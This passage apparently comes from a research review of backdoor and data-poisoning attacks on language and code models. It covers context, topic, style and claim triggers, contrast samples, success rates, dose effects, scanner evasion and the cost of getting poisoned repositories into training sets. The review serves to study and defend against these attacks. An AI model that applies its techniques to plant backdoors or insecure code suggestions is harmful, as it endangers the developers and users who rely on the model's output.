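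Without correctly labelled examples that lack the trigger, a network can learn to respond mostly to the kind of input, even when an explicit trigger is present in the poisoned data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) took a network that could already read handwritten digits and trained it further on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the false label 7. The training set also included correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, but none of 0 to 4. The network learned to label digits with the patch as 7, but it also gave that label to 83.5% of the digits 0 to 4 without the patch. Adding clean images of 0 to 4 removed the errors on unmarked digits and tied the behaviour to the patch.

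Clarke and colleagues found a similar pattern in a language model that they trained on risky financial advice. They asked it broad questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and counted harmful answers. A model without this training gave harmful answers 4.8% of the time.

| Poisoned samples | Marker | Ordinary instruction data | Harmful answers with the marker | Harmful answers without it |
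|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | None | None | – | 19–25% |
| 1,500 | None | 30,000 | – | 3–6% |
| 1,500 | A system prompt asking for evil behaviour | 30,000 | 49–54% | 3–5% |
| 6,000 | A meaningless tag | 30,000 | 39–44% | At most 4% |

A system prompt is a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's message. When the poisoned samples carried a marker, the harmful behaviour persisted despite the ordinary data, but appeared only when the marker was present. Ordinary data seemed to remove the behaviour when the samples had no marker, but it may have persisted in a narrower form. Those samples still shared a subject, and broad questions cannot show whether a request for financial advice would still have triggered the behaviour.

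### Aiming at one developer

Contrast samples do not always confine an attack to its intended context. When Schuster and colleagues fine-tuned a finished model directly on the poison, their attack on a chosen project was highly selective. Outside the project, the model's confidence in the insecure ECB mode fell from 7.7% to 0.3%, because the good samples taught it to avoid that choice. When the researchers instead planted the files in the training data of a model based on GPT-2, the attack also strongly affected other projects. The table shows how often the insecure option was the model's top suggestion. Before the attack, none of these figures was above 4%.

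| Insecure option | Chosen project | Other files |
|---|---|---|
| ECB encryption | 49.5% | 22.0% |
| Outdated SSL protocol | 46.3% | 25.0% |
| Too few rounds in password-based encryption | 37.7% | 25.4% |

The planted set had 3,000 bad and 3,000 good samples, and each bad sample repeated the identifying feature 11 times. Developers outside the target still received the insecure suggestion at least about half as often as those inside it. One possible reason is that direct fine-tuning focused on the security choices, while ordinary training covered all the code. Selectivity also varied with the type of model. In an older system called Pythia, the outdated SSL protocol became the top suggestion in 96.7% of cases in the targeted projects and 11.7% elsewhere.

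Aghakhani and colleagues tried a similar attack on the task of sending a requested file. They added a line naming a particular author to every poisoned file and put the original safe files back into the poison set as contrast samples. After one pass through the training data, attack@50 averaged 80.83% across three ways of writing the poison. After three passes, it was 75% for plain poisoned code, 70% for poison in docstrings and 45% for TrojanPuzzle. The corresponding attacks on all developers reached 80%, 80% and 77.5%.

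The test did not measure leakage, because the researchers added the author's line to each of their earlier prompts and reported no results for the same attack on prompts without it. A model that gave insecure suggestions regardless of the author could have scored just as well.

### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

Clarke and colleagues found that clean examples of the same task can strengthen the poison, although in the rough count they only weaken it. In their main experiment, Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, continued lists of numbers. The researchers told one copy to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists for a user named Michael. The lists contained no words, but a model can pick up habits from such data if it starts out identical to the model that wrote it, which is called subliminal learning.

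A fresh copy of the model trained only on these lists never answered ordinary questions in German, even when the prompt mentioned Michael. The team then added clean lists, which the uninstructed model had written for users with other names or no name. With 100,000 clean lists, the new model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and never answered anyone else in German.

The extra training steps did not cause the German output. Training on the poisoned lists alone for just as many steps still produced no German, and using twenty times as many poisoned lists raised the rate to at most 4%. With the training set fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate was zero with only clean or only poisoned data and peaked at 58.7% with 30% poison. A second set of runs reached only 36.7% at the same mixture, so the peak's height is less certain than its existence.

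The attack also works without subliminal learning. In another test, the poisoned samples paired Michael's requests for a bird species with names that had gone out of use since the 19th century, while the clean samples paired other users' requests with current names. Trained on 600 poisoned samples alone, Qwen3-8B answered general questions like someone from the 19th century 8.1% of the time. With 20,000 clean samples added, the rate was 71.9% for Michael and stayed low for other users. The true rates are probably lower, because the language model that scored the answers was lenient. When a person checked 220 answers from a second model that the scorer had marked positive, only 55.5% showed a coherent 19th-century character.

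Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression model. Every poisoned prompt contains both the number task and the name, so either could account for the German. Training favours small changes to the original model, and the task is a much more prominent feature than a name, so it is cheaper to link German to the task. That link is invisible in conversation, where nobody asks for number lists. Clean lists show that the task alone does not lead to German, which shifts the association to the name. The share of the habit that appears when Michael asks an ordinary question is

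$$L=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}},$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean samples, and $q$ measures from 0 to 1 how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The resistance to change works like a stock of imaginary counterexamples, $a$ of them with only the task and $c$ with only the name. For illustration, the researchers chose $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$. With 5,000 poisoned samples, $L$ is then 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 closely matched clean samples. With unrelated clean data, $q=0$ and $L$ stays at 3%. In the experiment, replacing all the clean lists with general instruction data likewise brought the German answers down to zero.

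The formula does not cover everything. A smaller model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the German habit from poisoned data alone when there was enough of it, reaching 100% with 200,000 samples. The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns slopes into training steps, also mattered, and German never appeared with one common type. In nearly all the language-model tests, the researchers trained only a small set of added parameters, and they did not try larger models or pre-training.

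The result also does not transfer directly to a Flask attack without a marker. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all samples, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tried. Clean data needs a feature that separates it from the poison, and clean Flask files have no such feature if the whole Flask task is the trigger. Those files would still counteract the poison. Clean files for other web frameworks could play the role of the clean lists, because they share the general task of building a page but lack Flask's specific features.

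### Conditions the training data never contained

A model can also tie harmful output to a subject instead of a name. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes that contained a poisonous ingredient if the dish was fish and were harmless otherwise. The data had no inserted marker, but the harmless recipes acted as contrast samples. The researchers then asked the models broad questions in both ordinary and sea-themed versions. When 20% of the training recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no harmful answers to the ordinary versions. It gave harmful answers 4.3% of the time when asked how to make quick money in the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

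These rates are low, but the questions have nothing to do with cooking. The model had linked harmful behaviour to a theme much broader than the fish dishes in its training data. The same researchers mixed insecure code with harmless conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions. When a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 22.3% with only 20% insecure code. For some questions, more insecure code made harmful answers less frequent, which dilution alone does not explain.

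Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025), in *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, study a more extreme case, the inductive backdoor. The model uses what it already knows to complete a pattern in its training data, and so infers a triggering condition that never appears there. Searching the data for the trigger would therefore find nothing.

In the bird-name test, from the same work, Clarke and colleagues report that training GPT-4.1 on the outdated names was enough to give it a broad 19th-century character, while open models showed a much weaker effect. The model generalised its *behaviour* beyond the training data, from bird names to a whole era. An inductive backdoor requires the model to generalise the *condition* in a similar way. Clarke and colleagues also describe an experiment in which 90 poisoned samples gave a model a certain character both with and without the trigger. When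 3,000 harmless samples were added, the character appeared only with the trigger, as usually happens when the training data includes contrasting examples.

Instructions the model never saw in training can also trigger harmful behaviour. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on answers that exploited a scoring rule, under a system prompt that told it only to satisfy the grading script. When these samples made up 20% of the training data, the model gave harmful answers to unrelated questions 15.7% of the time under the original prompt. Under a new prompt with similar wording that asked it to work out what the user needed, it still did so 9.5% of the time, compared with 5.0% for a model without this training. Dubiński and colleagues also found that a prompt similar in form to the training prompt but opposite in meaning could trigger harmful behaviour.

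Nobody can yet predict which shared feature of the poisoned files a model will learn as the trigger. Poisoned Flask files have many features in common, including Flask itself, HTML templates, visitors' requests and the Python language. If code models behave like the models in these experiments, the surrounding clean data partly determines which of those features becomes the trigger. The same poisoned files could then produce a backdoor for Flask in one company's model and for web programming in general in another's. An attacker who cannot see the rest of the training data would not know which backdoor to expect.

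## How often the attack succeeds in code models

Researchers have reported success rates from 0% to 100% for context attacks on code models. Part of the spread comes from differences in what they measured. Some counted how often the model's top suggestion was insecure, some counted prompts that produced at least one insecure output in ten or fifty, and some measured the share of all outputs that were insecure. Nearly all of these experiments date from before 2025 and are best treated as historical results. The largest model tested has about 6 billion parameters, and most have fewer than 1 billion.

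### Suggestions of a single word

In 2020, code completion tools typically offered a short list of ways to finish the current expression. Schuster and colleagues trained two code completion models on Python files from 2,800 popular GitHub repositories. One was based on GPT-2, a transformer with just over 100 million parameters. The other was their own version of Pythia, an older type of network that Microsoft had used in its Visual Studio editor.

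For an attack on all developers, the researchers inserted a line with an insecure choice, such as ECB encryption, into each of 800 randomly chosen files. They then trained one model of each type on ordinary files plus the poisoned files for all the insecure choices at once. To test the models, they inserted similar lines into 1,500 unseen files, stopped each line where the choice had to be made, and checked how the models ranked their suggestions.

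| Model | Insecure option | Top suggestion before | Top suggestion after | Average confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | ECB encryption | 0% | 100% | 88.2% |
| GPT-2 | Outdated SSL protocol | 2.2% | 90.5% | 60.9% |
| GPT-2 | Too few rounds in password-based encryption | 0.6% | 77.4% | 24.5% |
| Pythia | ECB encryption | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pythia | Outdated SSL protocol | 0% | 39.5% | 36.9% |

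The last two columns can differ widely. The low number of rounds was the top suggestion in 77.4% of files, but its average probability was only 24.5% because the rest was spread over many other numbers. A tool that always shows the top suggestion would offer the insecure number most of the time, while one that samples its output would offer it about a quarter of the time. The attack on Pythia failed, but it still raised the share of files with ECB among the top five suggestions from 72.8% to 91.8%.

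The set-up made the attack look easier than it would be in practice. Before the suggestions for encryption and SSL were ranked, a separate program removed any that did not belong to the right module. Because the researchers had inserted the test lines into unrelated files, the trigger was little more than the beginning of the line. They tried the attack on unaltered code from only three projects, using models fine-tuned directly on the poison. The models' confidence in the insecure option rose from 4–6% to 100% in all three.

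One of those projects encrypts data in one function and decrypts it in another. The model mostly suggested for the second function whatever the programmer had chosen in the first. A programmer who accepts one insecure suggestion may therefore get the same suggestion throughout the file.

### Four weaknesses in CodeGen

Later models wrote whole stretches of code, so Aghakhani and colleagues targeted complete calls instead of single words. They attacked three tasks besides the Flask page.

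| Weakness | Task | Why the target is insecure |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-79, cross-site scripting | Rendering a Flask page | It leaves special characters in visitors' input unescaped |
| CWE-22, path traversal | Sending a file that a visitor requests | It accepts paths that lead outside the intended folder |
| CWE-502, deserialization of untrusted data | Loading a YAML configuration file | It accepts instructions in the file that can run code |
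| CWE-89, SQL injection | Querying a database | Extra quotation marks cancel the driver's protection |

The TrojanPuzzle paper tests three kinds of poison. SIMPLE, its name for the approach of Schuster and colleagues, puts the insecure call in working code. COVERT and TROJANPUZZLE hide the call from filters. COVERT moves it to a place that scanners usually skip, and TROJANPUZZLE also leaves part of it out. None of the three uses an explicit trigger.

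The table gives average results for the four weaknesses, measured after one, two and three passes through the fine-tuning data. Each test used 160 poisoned files.

| Attack | Attack@10, 350 million parameters | Attack@50, 350 million parameters | Attack@10, 2.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLE | 41.88% | 56.88% | 35.42% |
| COVERT | 41.25% | 54.58% | 34.58% |
| TROJANPUZZLE | 20.42% | 38.54% | 18.54% |

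Before fine-tuning, the smaller model already wrote the insecure code for an average of about 4% of prompts in ten tries and 6% in fifty. The poison's effect is still large by comparison, but a model fine-tuned only on clean files would be a better baseline. The target for path traversal is fairly common in public code, so clean fine-tuning might also have made the model write it more often.

Success rates also vary widely between weaknesses. SIMPLE and COVERT reached an attack@10 of about 80% for path traversal, nearly twice their average across all four tasks. For SIMPLE after two passes, the paper gives both 72.5% and 80%, apparently from separate runs. The difference is three of the 40 prompts, a reasonable guide to how much chance affects these figures.

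More training did not help the attacker. After the third pass, SIMPLE's attack@10 had fallen to 36.88% in the smaller model and 28.75% in the larger one. For path traversal, it kept falling over a ten-pass run. The researchers had expected the opposite, because image classifiers fit poisoned samples more closely as training goes on.

The larger model was slightly harder to poison overall, but it learned the most complicated attack, TROJANPUZZLE, sooner. After one pass through the training data, the attack's success rate was 26.88% in the larger model and 18.13% in the smaller one. A larger model may need fewer examples to learn to copy the missing piece from the prompt.

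A developer who tested only general programming ability would have had little reason to suspect the larger model. After three passes of fine-tuning, the version poisoned with SIMPLE solved 34.76% of the 164 small programming problems within fifty tries, compared with 31.71% for the clean version. In the smaller model, the clean version solved 17.68%, compared with an average of 14.63% for the poisoned versions. Both differences amount to about five problems.

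Aghakhani and colleagues chose weaknesses partly based on what public code contains. Reviewers asked for a fifth example, improper input validation, but the researchers could not find real code with a suitable context. An attacker could write such code from scratch, but the researchers had decided to use only real code, so they did not measure how well invented examples would work.

### From English descriptions to insecure code

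Cotroneo and colleagues, who left the English descriptions unaltered and poisoned only the code, used a dataset of 823 pairs of description and Python code. For 255 of these, they had both a secure and an insecure version. The insecure versions cover 24 CWE entries, which the researchers sorted into three groups:

- unchecked user input, such as text that can inject a command
- insecure configuration, such as a connection that skips certificate checks
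- poor data protection, such as weak encryption.

The researchers tested Seq2Seq, an older network trained from scratch, and two models pre-trained on code, CodeBERT and the 220-million-parameter version of CodeT5+. In each run, they poisoned 20 training pairs from one group, or 2.9% of the training set, and then gave the model the 33 or 34 test descriptions for that group. Automatic scanners generally need complete programs, so people checked every output.

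| Model | Unchecked input | Insecure configuration | Poor data protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq | 8.8% | 9.1% | 6.1% |
| CodeBERT | 11.8% | 27.3% | 33.3% |
| CodeT5+ | 41.2% | 36.4% | 33.3% |

Without poison, none of the three models produced insecure code. The researchers counted one output per description, so their 41.2% is a stronger result than 41.88% in ten tries. But for them a success could be any weakness in the same group as the target, while Aghakhani and colleagues accepted only the exact target.

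The pre-trained models were easier to poison. Cotroneo and colleagues suggest that pre-training makes a model better at generating code and therefore at reproducing insecure code. Seq2Seq often failed to write correct code of any kind, so its low rates are not evidence of resistance. The attack also seems to work better when the insecure code is shorter. Across all doses and models, it succeeded 28.5% of the time for data protection, where changing one function name or number is often enough, and 18.9% of the time for unchecked input, where the insecure snippets are longer.

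The 2.9% poisoning rate understates how much of the relevant training data was poisoned. Two of the three groups have 73 insecure pairs each. If the 33 test descriptions for a group came from the same pairs, at most 40 were left for training, so poisoning 20 of them would make about half of the relevant training examples insecure. The researchers also tried poisoning 5 to 40 pairs, and the highest success rate was about 81%. At 40 pairs, the model would have seen almost no secure examples in those two groups.

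Making insecure versions by hand limits the size of such an attack. Improta (2024), in *Poisoning Programs by Un-Repairing Code*, proposed automating this step with a second model trained to do the reverse of code repair. The paper plans experiments in several programming languages but has no results. The plan includes a useful test that the other experiments lack, in which a developer pre-trains a model on poisoned data and then fine-tunes it on clean data.

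### The Flask attack again

The first version of the TROJANPUZZLE paper used explicit triggers and contrast samples, but a January 2024 revision dropped both. Yan and colleagues were then working on CodeBreaker, an attack that rewrites the insecure call so that scanners no longer recognise it. They had used explicit triggers in all their tests until then. After the revision, they repeated their Flask test with 160 poisoned files and without explicit triggers or contrast samples.

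With context as the trigger, three versions of the attack with different degrees of disguise produced insecure code for about 16 of 40 prompts in 50 tries (attack@50 of 39.17%, 38.33% and 40.83%, averaged over three passes through the data). With a comment as an explicit trigger, the same versions had produced insecure code for 18 to 25 of 40 prompts in only ten tries. The explicit trigger was clearly more reliable, but the poison set in that earlier test also had 20 original files instead of 10 and included contrast samples.

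This result also helps explain why the Flask weakness was the hardest for Aghakhani and colleagues. Two possible reasons were the rarity of the insecure call and competition from some 440 secure examples. Yan and colleagues found 536 files that call `render_template` among 432,243, so a fine-tuning set of 80,000 would include only about 100 secure examples. The 160 poisoned files would have outnumbered them, yet the attack still failed on most prompts in fifty tries. Competition from secure examples therefore can't be the whole explanation. An unfamiliar target probably also makes the attack harder, and the disguised versions were even less familiar and somewhat longer than the usual insecure call.

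An insecure suggestion also has to work as code, or the programmer will throw it away. Yan and colleagues read 10,800 outputs from their tests that used a comment as the trigger. Of the outputs that contained the target in some form, 97.2% and 98.2% were fully functional with the two lighter disguises, and 84.6% with the heaviest. The heaviest disguise takes more tokens, and the model sometimes reached its length limit before finishing.

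Programmers who saw such code mostly accepted it. In a laboratory study, ten people with an average of 5.7 years of programming experience completed one task with a poisoned model and another with a clean one, without knowing that the study was about security. Nine of them copied at least one of the two insecure pieces of code without checking it properly. The tenth, who was generally unhappy with the quality of such tools, edited the suggestion but left the weakness in place. Six of the ten had a background in security. The group is too small for a reliable percentage, and participants had a ready-made skeleton to fill in, but the result supports the assumption that programmers check suggestions only lightly.

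### A licence line as part of the context

*Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2024) covers the widest range of weaknesses and model sizes. The attack targets developers whose files contain a particular line, such as a notice about the GNU General Public License, which appears in 0.13% of the files in the training data. The victims write the line themselves, but the attack is not strictly poisoning-only. Every altered sample contains a version of the line, and about one in seven samples in the poison set is an unaltered file used as a contrast sample.

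One study generalised TROJANPUZZLE, in which the hidden piece of the target also appears in the prompt. In the new version, the hidden piece need not appear in the prompt, and the model has to learn a rule for deriving it from text that does. The study fine-tuned CodeGen models of three sizes with a poisoning rate of 2% and generated ten outputs for each of about 120 prompts. The table shows the share of outputs that contained the target when the prompt included the licence line.

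| Target | 350 million parameters | 2 billion | 6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending files from outside the folder (CWE-22) | 64% | 77% | 73% |
| ECB encryption (CWE-327) | 57% | 69% | 13% |
| Unsafe loading of YAML (CWE-502) | 41% | 14% | 12% |
| Skipping certificate checks (CWE-295) | 17% | 15% | 22% |
| Too few rounds in password hashing (CWE-916) | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Unescaped Flask pages (CWE-79) | 1% | 1% | 0% |

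The success rates for path traversal are very high, given that they cover all outputs rather than the best of ten. The Flask attack failed almost completely. Rubel and colleagues explain the failure much as Aghakhani and colleagues do, saying that the target is rare code for a common task.

A weakness can have a low rate in this table without being hard to plant. Rubel and colleagues got the smallest model to use too few hashing rounds in 68% of outputs with the older method, in which the hidden piece appears in the prompt, but in only 1% with the new method. The gap comes from how they hid the target, and they did not test any poison that left it visible. Hiding part of the target halved the success rate in the experiments of Aghakhani and colleagues, so leaving it visible might have raised the rate here too.

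Model size had no consistent effect on the attack's success rate. The older method produced the path traversal target in 66% of outputs from the smallest model, 37% from the middle one and 67% from the largest. For password hashing, the rate fell from 68% in the smallest model to 2% and 19% in the two larger models, because they tended to add extra digits to the number, which made it harmless.

Without the licence line, which marks the attack's intended victims, the share of insecure outputs was mostly below 10%. For ECB encryption in the largest model, however, it was 12%, almost the same as with the line, so the line had no real effect there. For YAML, the smallest model wrote the unsafe call in at least one of ten tries for 30% of prompts without the line. That figure fell to between 3% and 5% after the researchers pruned the model and retrained it on clean files. The poison therefore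 probably caused most of the 30%, which means that the model had partly learned to respond to the task alone.

### Share or absolute number

An attacker can choose how many poisoned files to publish, but not how much clean data is in the training set. If the attack's success depends only on the number of poisoned files, and not on their share of the data, collecting more clean data does not protect the developer.

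When Aghakhani and colleagues doubled their fine-tuning set without adding poison, the average attack@10 fell only slightly, to 36.25% for SIMPLE, 34.79% for COVERT and 20.0% for TROJANPUZZLE. When they tripled the set to 240,000 files for path traversal, the best result for SIMPLE fell from 80% to 77.5%, a difference of one prompt, and the other two attacks did as well as before.

The tripled set of 240,000 files was a mild test, because path traversal is the task with the fewest secure examples to counteract the poison. The set would include only about 86 secure path traversal examples, so the 160 poisoned files still outnumbered them by almost two to one. Flask would have been a harder test, with about 1,300 secure examples.

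Rubel and colleagues tested the older of their two methods on the smallest model, raising the poisoning rate in two steps. Each step increased both the number and the share of poisoned files.

| Target | 0.2% poison | 1% poison | 2% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending files from outside the folder | 13% | 64% | 66% |
| Too few rounds in password hashing | 32% | 65% | 68% |
| SQL injection | 11% | 7% | 6% |

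The first two attacks succeeded much more often after the first increase in poison, but barely improved after the second. The third did not work at any dose. For comparison, a model fine-tuned on clean data wrote the target in 3% of outputs. Adding more of the same poison therefore seems to stop helping beyond a certain dose, and no dose makes a badly designed attack work.

Most of these poisoned files were copies. Rubel and colleagues started with 40 originals per weakness, and Aghakhani and colleagues with 10. To test whether the copies were necessary, Rubel and colleagues took the relevant functions from the originals and put each one in a different host file. Four of the six attacks still produced the target in 46% to 64% of outputs, but the attacks on YAML and certificate checks lost most of their effect. The odd combinations of functions in the new files may have caused some of the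 loss.

The best-known result concerns explicit triggers. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues pre-trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Each poisoned document contained a rare marker followed by gibberish, and the models learned to produce gibberish after the marker.

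This fits the view of Aghakhani and colleagues that the number of poisoned files matters more than their share. But there is good reason to doubt that the result fully applies to a context attack. Clean text almost never contains a rare marker, so adding more of it does not contradict the poison. A larger collection of public code, however, also contains more secure Flask files, which do contradict it. If 0.55% of files render a Flask page, as in the collection of Aghakhani and colleagues, a training set of 80 million Python files would hold about 440,000 secure examples. The 250 poisoned files would be less than 0.1% of the examples for that task.

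The best predictor of a context attack's success is probably the share of insecure examples among the training samples for the same task. This would explain why 20 poisoned pairs had such a large effect on Cotroneo and colleagues' small models, and why enlarging the fine-tuning set made so little difference to path traversal. It does not explain why Yan and colleagues' Flask attack did poorly, since the poisoned files probably outnumbered the secure ones. Testing the idea would require a training set in which secure examples of the task vastly outnumber poisoned ones, which none of these experiments had.

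An attacker could get around the problem by choosing a rare task or a little-used library, for which public code has few secure examples, but the attack would then reach fewer victims. The attacker could also publish more files, which costs little. In the conference version of their paper, Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger (2025) put the price of a GitHub star at about two dollars and cite 600 stars as enough for some collections. At that rate, an attacker could get a repository included for about $1,200, and some well-known training sets require no stars.

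### Current models

The experiments leave little doubt that a few hundred poisoned files, or fewer, can change what a small model writes in an ordinary situation, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often the attack would succeed in current models.

Scale is the most obvious gap, but it may not be the most important. In tests by Aghakhani and colleagues, the attack's success rate fell slightly as models grew from 350 million to 2.7 billion parameters. In tests by Rubel and colleagues on models of up to 6 billion parameters, it rose with size in some cases and fell in others. These figures don't suggest that size alone protects a model. A larger model has usually seen more secure code, which should help it resist the attack, but it can also learn from fewer examples.

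The timing of the poison favours the attacker in every experiment on CodeGen, because the researchers put the poisoned files in the last training data and tested the model right afterwards. Developers of current coding assistants usually continue training after the public code stage, using instructions, worked examples and feedback on the results. This later training might weaken the association or leave it untouched. Improta's proposed experiment, with poisoned pre-training and clean fine-tuning, would have been a first step towards finding out which.

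The test prompts also differ from much of how code models are used today. Aghakhani and colleagues cut each file off just before the secure call, so the model had to choose which call to write immediately, with all the relevant code in the prompt. An assistant that writes a whole program from a request makes that choice after writing most of the context itself. It might use a framework other than Flask and never produce the trigger, or it might write the typical Flask code that triggers the insecure call and then repeat that call on every page of the site.

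All the experiments used Python, and most of the targets differ from secure code by a single call, name or number. Of the attacks that targeted one specific weakness, path traversal was consistently among the easiest and the Flask page among the hardest. The insecure code for path traversal was already fairly common in public repositories, and even the unpoisoned CodeGen model sometimes wrote it. A developer checking where a model is most exposed could therefore start with the insecure code it already sometimes writes.

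## Topics, styles, speakers and settings as triggers

Context attacks on code are easy to measure because a program can search the output for a particular insecure call. But implicit contextual triggers also include the subject of a question, the style of a text, a person's voice and the folder an agent is working in, and researchers have tried all of these. In several of the experiments the attacker also controlled the training, so not all the results apply to an attacker who can only plant data.

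### Questions about a subject

Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, made a chatbot answer questions about a chosen subject as if the user had added a hidden instruction, which they call a virtual prompt. If the subject is Joe Biden and the virtual prompt asks for a negative description, a user who asks about Biden's health care plan gets a slanted analysis. With $C$ for the set of prompts about the subject and $p$ for the virtual prompt, the attacker wants the model $M$ to behave as follows, where $\oplus$ joins two texts:

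$$M(x)=\begin{cases}\text{response to } x\oplus p & \text{if } x\in C,\\ \text{response to } x & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

To make the poisoned samples, the researchers collected answers that a language model gave with the virtual prompt attached. They then deleted the virtual prompt, which left ordinary questions with slanted answers. The attacker changes only the training data and adds no contrast samples. Anyone who later asks the poisoned model about the subject triggers a slanted answer.

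The team put 520 of these samples into the 52,000 used to fine-tune Alpaca, a chatbot with 7 billion parameters, and then asked it 200 new questions per subject. The table shows the share of negative answers. For comparison, they also put the instruction directly into an unpoisoned model's prompt, and trained another model on samples made using the same instruction but questions on random subjects.

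| Subject | No poison | No poison, instruction typed openly | Poisoned samples on random subjects | Poisoned samples on this subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0.0% | 11.0% | 10.5% | 44.5% |
| OpenAI | 6.0% | 21.0% | 34.5% | 72.0% |
| Abortion | 10.0% | 25.5% | 22.0% | 32.0% |

Poisoned samples about the target subject worked better than explicitly asking the model for the slant. With 52 poisoned samples, 40% of answers about Biden were negative, and with 26 samples, 26% were. Doubling the number of samples from 520 had no further effect, probably because some questions can't be answered with a slant, such as whose vice president Biden was. The researchers suggest that abortion was the hardest subject because the model's training data already contained so much about it.

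Another version added a harmless line of code to the model's Python programs. The line appeared in 39.6% of answers to Python problems and leaked into only 3.0% of answers to Java problems, a neighbouring context.

In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) retested the attack on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Their attacker is the model's developer, who can use any amount of poison. A language model scored the answers for negativity from 0 to 1, and the unpoisoned model's answers scored 0.13 on each of the three subjects, abortion, Biden and OpenAI. When poison made up 5% of the training set, the scores rose to 0.25, 0.45 and 0.51 respectively. When the whole training set was poison, the scores were no higher, at 0.24, 0.44 and 0.49.

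Poisoning produced barely any measurable positive slant in the retest. The best score was 0.10, compared with 0.13 without poison. The original experiment was limited in the same way, because the clean Alpaca model was already positive about Biden in 82.5% of its answers.

Das and colleagues conclude that topic triggers generally produce more negative slant than inserted words. Virtual Prompt Injection averaged 0.37 in its basic form, while two attacks with inserted words averaged 0.21 and 0.22. But the Virtual Prompt Injection samples contained answers from GPT-4, a stronger model than Llama. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama on slanted answers that it had written itself, the topic trigger averaged 0.21, although a version that trained on preferences between answers reached 0.29. The quality of the poisoned answers may therefore explain much of the topic trigger's advantage.

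### A single claim

A trigger can be much narrower than a subject like a president, which covers a huge number of texts. *Claim-Guided Textual Backdoor Attack for Practical Applications* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses a particular factual claim as the trigger to attack models that label texts as real or fake news, as misinformation, or by political party. One example is the false story that Donald Trump had announced the launch of a vaccine by the company Roche. The attacker wants the model to mislabel texts that repeat this story but label other texts about Trump correctly.

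The researchers used software to extract checkable claims about named people and things from each training text, and grouped similar claims. They then chose one group and reversed the label of every text containing a claim from it. Anyone who submits a text with such a claim activates the backdoor. The attack requires more than poisoned data, because the attacker also trains and publishes the model. One training stage brings texts with the same claim closer together in the model's internal representation. In the next stage, an extra output layer learns to tell poisoned texts from clean ones, and the attacker removes this layer before publication. Correctly labelled texts with other claims serve as contrast samples.

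With BERT, a widely used text model, the attack reversed the label of 88.5% of new texts containing the chosen fake-news claims. Accuracy on other texts was 96.3%, compared with 97.0% for a clean model. Success depended heavily on how similar the new texts were to the poisoned ones. Across the groups of claims, the correlation between success and average distance in the representation was −0.91, and groups below a certain distance averaged 95% success. This fits the idea that a learned behaviour spreads to inputs the model represents in similar ways. The attack needs texts that make clear claims, and early attempts on short film reviews failed.

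### Coding style and writing style

A context can also be the form of an input. Many programmers use a formatter, a tool that automatically rearranges spacing and line breaks by fixed rules. In *Poison with Style*, Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) trained code models to write vulnerable code when the existing code follows the rules of the formatter Yapf. Developers activate the behaviour unknowingly by keeping the formatter switched on. The researchers found that 68% of the popular Python projects they examined require contributors to follow a particular style.

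The attacker trains the model in two rounds and then publishes it as a secure coding assistant. The first round trains the model to complete ordinary code in five popular styles. The second trains it on equal numbers of vulnerable completions for code in the Yapf style and secure completions for code not in that style.

The main experiment used a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, much larger than the models in the earlier attacks on code completion. The table shows how often the poisoned model wrote vulnerable code when completing real scripts. The first two columns cover scripts related to the weakness, and the last covers randomly chosen scripts.

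| Weakness | Related script, Yapf style | Related script, unformatted | Random script, Yapf style |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-20, improper input validation | 90.9% | 5.8% | 46.8% |
| CWE-22, path traversal | 64.8% | 5.4% | 29.8% |
| CWE-78, command injection | 80.9% | 3.6% | 30.8% |
| CWE-79, cross-site scripting | 95.2% | 9.5% | 83.2% |
| CWE-89, SQL injection | 35.3% | 1.1% | 1.0% |

For CWE-20, the original model wrote vulnerable code 3.4% of the time with or without the style, so the attack raised the rate on unformatted scripts by only 2.4 percentage points. The style alone rarely worked as well. For SQL injection, it had almost no effect unless the script also involved databases, so the trigger was the combination of style and task. The middle column covers only unformatted code, so it may understate the rate of vulnerable code for developers who use a different formatter.

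Cross-site scripting was the easiest weakness to plant here, though it was among the hardest to plant in CodeGen through poisoned data. The models differ, but the attacker's control over training probably explains much of this. The attack also lowered scores on a standard programming test. The model poisoned for CWE-20 solved 80.0% of the problems, down from 85.4%, and the one poisoned for SQL injection solved 73.8%.

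Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers*, applied the idea to prose with an attack called BadStyle. They had a language model rewrite texts in one of six styles, including biblical, legal and informal English, while keeping the meaning. When triggered, the poisoned model adds a line that sends readers to the attacker's website. In tests on tasks the attacker had not known about in advance, the biblical style activated the backdoor at least 97.0% of the time, and other inputs activated it at most 2.5% of the time.

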